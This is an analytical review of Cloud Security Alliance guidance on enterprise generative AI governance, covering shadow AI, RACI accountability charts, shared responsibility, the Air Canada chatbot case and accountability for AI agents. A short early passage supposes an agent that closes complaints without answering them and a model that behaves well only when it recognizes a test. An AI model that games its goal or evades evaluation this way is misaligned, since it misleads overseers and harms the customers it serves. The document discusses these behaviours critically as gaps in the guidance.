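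Other parts of the paper come closer to the older meaning. Under the entry on security policies, companies should decide who may challenge a project and have steps ready for shutting an application down until they have fixed a problem. The entry on activity monitoring recommends a confidential whistleblower program with protection from retribution. These measures probably matter more than another training course. But the whistleblower program is for reports of suspected shadow AI. An employee who believes an approved model is dangerous needs such a channel at least as much, and extending the program to cover those reports would take very little.

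In the paper, "safety" broadly and rather loosely covers security against attackers, bias, legal compliance and reliability. The problems it lists for safety evaluations are hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), overreliance, bias and harmful outputs. Huang and Huang mention "unintended consequences" but don't discuss models that pursue goals nobody intended. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent might close them all without answering. The monitoring described in the paper could catch that, but it would be much less useful against a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. None of the 26 duties addresses this possibility. The gap was understandable in 2024, when most companies were buying chatbots, but it is more serious for a company whose agents can send emails and make payments.

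### Shadow AI

The people who create shadow AI fall into two groups. Data scientists, developers and IT staff have direct access to models and infrastructure, so they might use a company model for a personal project or install an unreviewed tool. Everyone else is more likely to use an online product. A marketing team might upload customer records to a service that sorts them into segments, or a manager might use an AI tool to evaluate employees without understanding its limits. Most probably mean no harm and just want to work faster.

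The search for shadow AI starts with the inventory of known AI systems. In a gap analysis, the company compares its actual AI use with the use it wants, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a guide, and plans how to close each gap. Network monitoring can reveal connections to an AI service that isn't in the inventory, and security software on laptops can reveal unapproved programs. Data loss prevention tools can block a message that contains customer records. None of these tools would detect an employee who reads a complaint on a work screen and types it into a chatbot on a personal phone.

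This makes it hard to calculate one of the paper's measures, the percentage of unauthorized use that a company detects and deals with, because, as with the inventory, nobody knows the true total. An anonymous survey would give a rough estimate. If 200 of 1,000 employees admit to using unapproved tools and monitoring has identified 50 people, the company is finding about a quarter of the users.

Huang and Huang also recommend giving people less reason to go around the rules, by providing a central platform of approved tools, easy options for non-technical staff, and an efficient process for requesting anything else. This is good advice, because employees have more reason to use AI on a personal phone when they lack a decent approved chatbot or have to wait six weeks for an answer to a request.

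The paper also warns that overly intrusive monitoring can damage trust and morale, and that companies need to follow privacy rules when they track employees' activity. Intrusive monitoring could also make shadow AI harder to find, because the paper's approach relies partly on employees to report unapproved tools, and people who feel spied on are less likely to help.

### CSA's survey on governance policies

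CSA has since published survey evidence on whether governance of this kind helps. It surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in the summer of 2025 and released the results that December in *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025). According to CSA's press release, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

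Only 26% of respondents said their organization had comprehensive policies on AI security, and another 64% had partial guidelines or were still developing policies. The Cloud Security Alliance's accompanying article, *AI Security Governance* (2025), compares the three groups.

| | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in protecting AI systems | 48% | 23% | 16% |
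| Already training staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Early adopters of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Have tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |

The group with comprehensive policies had only about 78 people, so 48% of it is about 37 people. Still, the gap between 48% and 23% is probably too large to be chance.

The survey doesn't show that the policies made anyone more secure, because it measured confidence, which can be high even at a company that has never looked for intruders. Large companies with big security budgets are more likely to write thorough policies and to protect their systems well, so the budget could explain both. The influence could also run the other way, since a company that already has its AI under control will find it easier to write a policy. The same person also rated both the policies and the confidence, so an optimist would tend to rate both highly.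 Google sells AI and cloud services, and its Secure AI Framework is one of the two that the article recommends by name, though Google's role doesn't make the figures wrong.

The Cloud Security Alliance also argues that formal governance reduces shadow AI because employees have less incentive to get around the security team. This is plausible for the same reason that approved tools are a good idea, but the article gives no figures on shadow AI in companies with and without policies. A better test would follow similar companies for a few years and compare their security incidents before and after some of them adopted policies. Researchers would still have to allow for new monitoring, since a company that adds it will probably find more incidents at first.

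## Who is accountable when an organization deploys generative AI

Several companies usually share the work of running a generative AI system, and each has to divide its share among its staff. The first paper's AI shared responsibility model shows how the work is split between companies, and the RACI line under each duty shows which staff are responsible, accountable, consulted or informed.

### The split between companies

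Shared responsibility is an idea from cloud computing. A company that rents a server expects the cloud provider to lock the building and replace broken disks, but the company must protect its own passwords. Huang and Huang apply the idea to AI by dividing an AI product into three layers.

| Layer | Who is in charge | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | AI platform provider | Model safety and security; tuning; accountability; design; training and governance; computing and data infrastructure |
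| Application | Owner of the application | Plugins and data connections; application design; application infrastructure; AI safety system |
| Usage | Users and their organization | User training and accountability; acceptable use policy; login and device controls; data governance |

Both the platform and the application layer include safety filtering. This makes sense because an AI lab can't know an airline's refund rules and the airline can't retrain the lab's model. But Huang and Huang don't specify which company has to stop which kind of bad answer, so each could assume the other is handling it. They also list "model accountability" as a platform task without defining it. A hurried reader could make the costly mistake of concluding that the lab is accountable for whatever the airline's chatbot tells a customer.

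The customer's share of responsibility grows with how much of the system it controls. With software as a service, such as a finished chatbot, the provider handles the infrastructure, security controls and compliance measures, and the customer mainly configures the product. With a platform service, the customer builds its own product on the provider's model and is responsible for using the model safely, for the training data and for adjusting the model's behavior. With an infrastructure service, the customer rents only computers and manages everything on them, including the model.

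The description of platform services doesn't fit every customer. Huang and Huang's example of what the customer adjusts is "weights and biases", the numbers inside a model that determine its answers. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see those numbers, but it can write instructions, supply documents and sometimes pay to fine-tune a copy.

Microsoft has an *Artificial Intelligence Shared Responsibility Model* with the same three layers and almost the same tasks. CSA's version looks like an adaptation, although Huang and Huang don't list Microsoft's model among their references. Microsoft's version is easier to use because it has a chart of who handles each task under each type of service, while the first paper has a short description of each service. Microsoft's general cloud guidance is also clearer about customers' minimum responsibilities, which always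 include their data, devices, accounts and access, whatever they rent.

A vendor has an interest in how responsibilities are divided between it and its customers. Most of the division is still reasonable because it assigns each task to the company that can do it, such as server repairs to the vendor and staff training to the customer. The vendor's interest matters more for tasks that either company could do, such as filtering, so a customer should settle in the contract who does them.

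### Who answers inside the company

A recount of the first paper's 35 RACI lines gives the following totals.

| Accountable party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | 12 |
| Managers and heads of development, engineering or operations | 7 |
| Chief technology officer (CTO) | 4 |
| Chief data officer | 2 |
| Chief AI officer | 1 |
| Chief risk officer | 1 |
| Chief privacy officer | 1 |
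| Solution owner | 1 |
| Data Governance Board | 1 |
| One officer "or" another | 5 |

The CISO is accountable for five of the six duties on finding and fixing weaknesses. The chief information officer or the CTO is accountable for the sixth, the asset inventory. This split could cause trouble because the CISO's team can only scan the models it knows about. If an attacker breaks into a model missing from the inventory, the CISO and the inventory's owner could each blame the other.

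The chief AI officer's one duty is approving models for deployment. The project management team does the work, and only the leaders of business units are consulted. Huang and Huang describe a wider review in the same entry, with data scientists, risk managers and sometimes lawyers, but the RACI line omits them. Neither version includes the security team, although IT security is consulted when the company verifies a new model before deployment. The chief AI officer's job is to put AI to use across the company, and business leaders usually want the product, so everyone with a formal say has a reason to approve. A company could easily add the security team to the approval as well.

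All five "or" entries include the CTO:

- verifying new models: chief data officer or CTO
- canary releases: head of AI operations or CTO
- rollback: head of AI operations or CTO
- retiring models: data governance officer or CTO
- asset inventory: chief information officer or CTO

These entries don't strictly follow the one-person rule, but they do little harm because "or" means the company should choose one of the options, which leaves one person accountable.

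The second paper breaks the rule more seriously. Seven of its 26 duties have two or more accountable executives, and three others have none. One of the seven also lists a chief ethics officer "if applicable". The worst entry is on audit logs, the records of who did what in an AI system. Huang and Huang mark five executives as accountable: the chief data officer, CTO, CISO, chief AI officer and chief privacy officer. All five are also marked responsible, along with 22 other teams and officers.

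Shared accountability can work if each executive has a separate duty. The privacy officer, for example, is accountable for whether the logs respect privacy. However, the CTO and the chief AI officer have an identically worded duty to ensure that AI systems have logging built in. If a chatbot went live without logs, neither would clearly be at fault.

### Where the two papers disagree

| Task | Accountable in the first paper | Accountable in the second paper |
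|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI inventory | Chief information officer or CTO | Chief data officer and CISO |
| Assess a model's risks | Chief risk officer | AI ethics officer |
| Monitor models in use | Head of AI operations | AI governance committee |

No executive appears in both columns for any of these tasks. The second paper also assigns risk inconsistently. Its entry on risk assessments makes the CISO and the chief AI officer accountable, while its audit table assigns technical risks to the CTO. Some of this variation is harmless, since an auditor who examines a risk assessment shouldn't be the person who wrote it. The difference over the inventory is harder to justify, because both papers describe much the same list of models, datasets and tools.

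Huang and Huang advise settling the duties first and then adapting the roles, which is a good answer to an objection about job titles. A company with no chief AI officer can assign model approval to someone else, and it doesn't matter much whether the CTO or the chief data officer is responsible for the inventory, as long as everyone knows which.

The advice is much weaker on the number of accountable people. A company that adapts the audit log entry starts with five names and no advice on narrowing them to one. The first two papers never state the one-person rule or name anyone to settle a dispute between executives. In the entry on data drift, Huang and Huang write that a RACI chart "helps exclude duplications and loopholes in responsibilities", then suggest three accountable executives, each within their own "scopes of responsibility". A sentence telling readers to choose one accountable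 person for each duty would have fixed most of this.

The predicted shift of duties from the CISO to the chief AI officer had still not happened by the second paper. The CISO is accountable, alone or with others, for 13 of the 26 duties in that paper. The chief AI officer is accountable for seven, but solely accountable for only one, the gap analysis of shadow AI.

### The board

The board of directors mostly receives information. In the RACI table on board reporting, the board's risk committee is accountable for risk management and compliance, while the chief risk officer does the work. The CEO is accountable for disclosure to outsiders, and a business unit leader is accountable for reports on how well the AI performs.

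The board's role in AI policy is unclear. The text has directors approve the responsible AI framework, but the table makes the chief risk officer accountable for developing it and lists the board only as Informed. These are compatible if the officer drafts the framework and the board votes on it, but a company that copied only the table would skip the vote. For external audits, one table makes the CEO accountable and another makes the board's risk committee accountable. The committee is the better choice because a CEO who chooses the auditor has a say in who judges the CEO's own decisions.

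### A chatbot gives false refund advice

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a useful test of these assignments. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada didn't pay claims made after travel, a policy described on another page of its website. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

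Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't describe the chatbot's technology, which may well have been older than today's language models.

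Suppose an airline builds a similar chatbot on a model hosted by an AI lab, and the chatbot makes the same mistake. The first two papers would divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's risks | Risk management team, data governance committee | Chief risk officer |
| Verify the new model | AI development team | Chief data officer or CTO |
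| Approve it for customers | Project management team | Chief AI officer |
| Monitor it | AI operations team | Head of AI operations |
| Respond to the incident | IT security, cybersecurity and AI operations teams | CISO |
| Return to an older version | Deployment team | Head of AI operations or CTO |
| Communicate about the incident | Communications and AI development teams | CTO |

(The entries on incident response and communication come from the second paper, and the others from the first.)

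The table doesn't list whoever runs the airline's refunds. That person knows the fare rules and would probably be the first to hear complaints, but would at most be consulted before approval, as a business unit leader. The CISO would be in charge of the incident, even though it didn't involve an attack.

Ordinary monitoring could easily miss the mistake. Suppose customers ask the chatbot 100,000 questions a month and it answers 99% correctly. If it then starts getting all 500 questions about bereavement fares wrong, its overall accuracy falls only to about 98.5%, a drop the head of AI operations might reasonably ignore. Someone from the refunds department who tested 20 questions about bereavement fares would find the problem in an afternoon. The airline should therefore make the head of refunds accountable for whether the chatbot's advice matches the fare rules, and leave the technical duties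 where they are.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the third paper applies the RACI model to each of its three areas, including supplier management, and discusses how responsibility for AI differs from responsibility for ordinary IT. The airline would need a supplier manager who knows what the lab has promised, for example whether it will give notice before changing the model.

### Accountability and liability

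None of these assignments would determine who pays the customer. A RACI chart makes employees accountable to their employer. If the chief AI officer approved a chatbot that nobody had tested, the airline could cut the officer's bonus or hire a replacement. The airline's liability to the customer doesn't depend on the chart, so the airline can't defend itself by showing that the CTO was supposed to check the answers.

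The shared responsibility model doesn't move liability either. The airline might recover some money from the AI lab if their contract allows it, but only after the customer had won. Commercial terms also often limit what a provider owes and warn that answers may be wrong.

Officers can be personally liable, but usually for their own actions. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after a data breach. His guilt did not depend on whether a RACI chart named him as accountable for security.

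A responsibility chart can still serve as evidence in a dispute. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. An airline that could name the person responsible and show recorded tests of its chatbot's refund answers would be in a better position than one that had listed five accountable executives but run no tests. Regulators may ask for similar evidence, such as details of the people who oversee a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

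### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA's later AI Controls Matrix assigns controls to organizations rather than executives. The first edition, from July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 domains. It distinguishes among cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which supply the tools that connect models to applications. This is more precise than the first paper's three layers, because a company can look up a control and see which of these organizations should carry it out.

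In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published implementation guidelines for version 1.1 of the AICM, which keeps the 18 domains. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describe an application provider as "responsible and accountable" for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it offers. Under the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a customer is responsible for designing and enforcing controls within its own organization.

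Under these definitions, an airline that builds its chatbot on a hosted model is an application provider, and an airline that buys a finished chatbot is a customer. The second airline has fewer controls to carry out and can ask the seller for evidence about the rest. But a passenger who gets false advice would have much the same complaint against either airline, and the reasoning in Moffatt's case didn't depend on who had built the chatbot.

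CSA's assurance program, STAR for AI, lets outsiders see some of this evidence. CSA launched it in October 2025 with two levels. At Level 1, an organization answers a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes the answers in CSA's registry. Level 2 also requires a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which brings in an outside auditor. Level 1 is useful mainly because a false public answer could embarrass the organization later. Level 2 is stronger, but it still concerns how a company manages AI, so an AI lab could reach both levels without knowing an airline's bereavement policy.

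The matrix and the papers work best together. An airline could use the matrix to find the controls it is responsible for, then use the RACI method in the papers to assign one person to each.

### Who owns the actions of an AI agent

The assignments get harder to apply when the chatbot can act as well as talk. If the airline lets it pay refunds, the chatbot could be Responsible in RACI terms, since it does the work, but it would make no sense to call it Accountable. Nobody can discipline a chatbot or make it repay the money, so a person has to be accountable for what it does.

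To find the person accountable for an AI agent's action, a company first has to know which agent acted. If an agent issues refunds through an employee's account, the logs will show the employee's name, even if the employee never saw the refunds. CSA's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025) recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, with a record of where it came from and what it is allowed to do.

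*Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a CSA survey report commissioned by the identity company Strata, found that fewer than a third of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person everywhere their agents ran. Strata sells products for this problem. But respondents were rating their own companies and probably overrated their record-keeping, so the true share may be lower.

Tracing an action to a person is also less useful if that person couldn't have stopped it. An agent that wrongly pays 300 refunds of $400 overnight has spent $120,000 before its owner arrives at work. A daily limit of $10,000 would have stopped it after 25 refunds. The owner should therefore be someone who can set that limit and switch the agent off, which is another reason for the airline to choose the head of refunds rather than the CISO.
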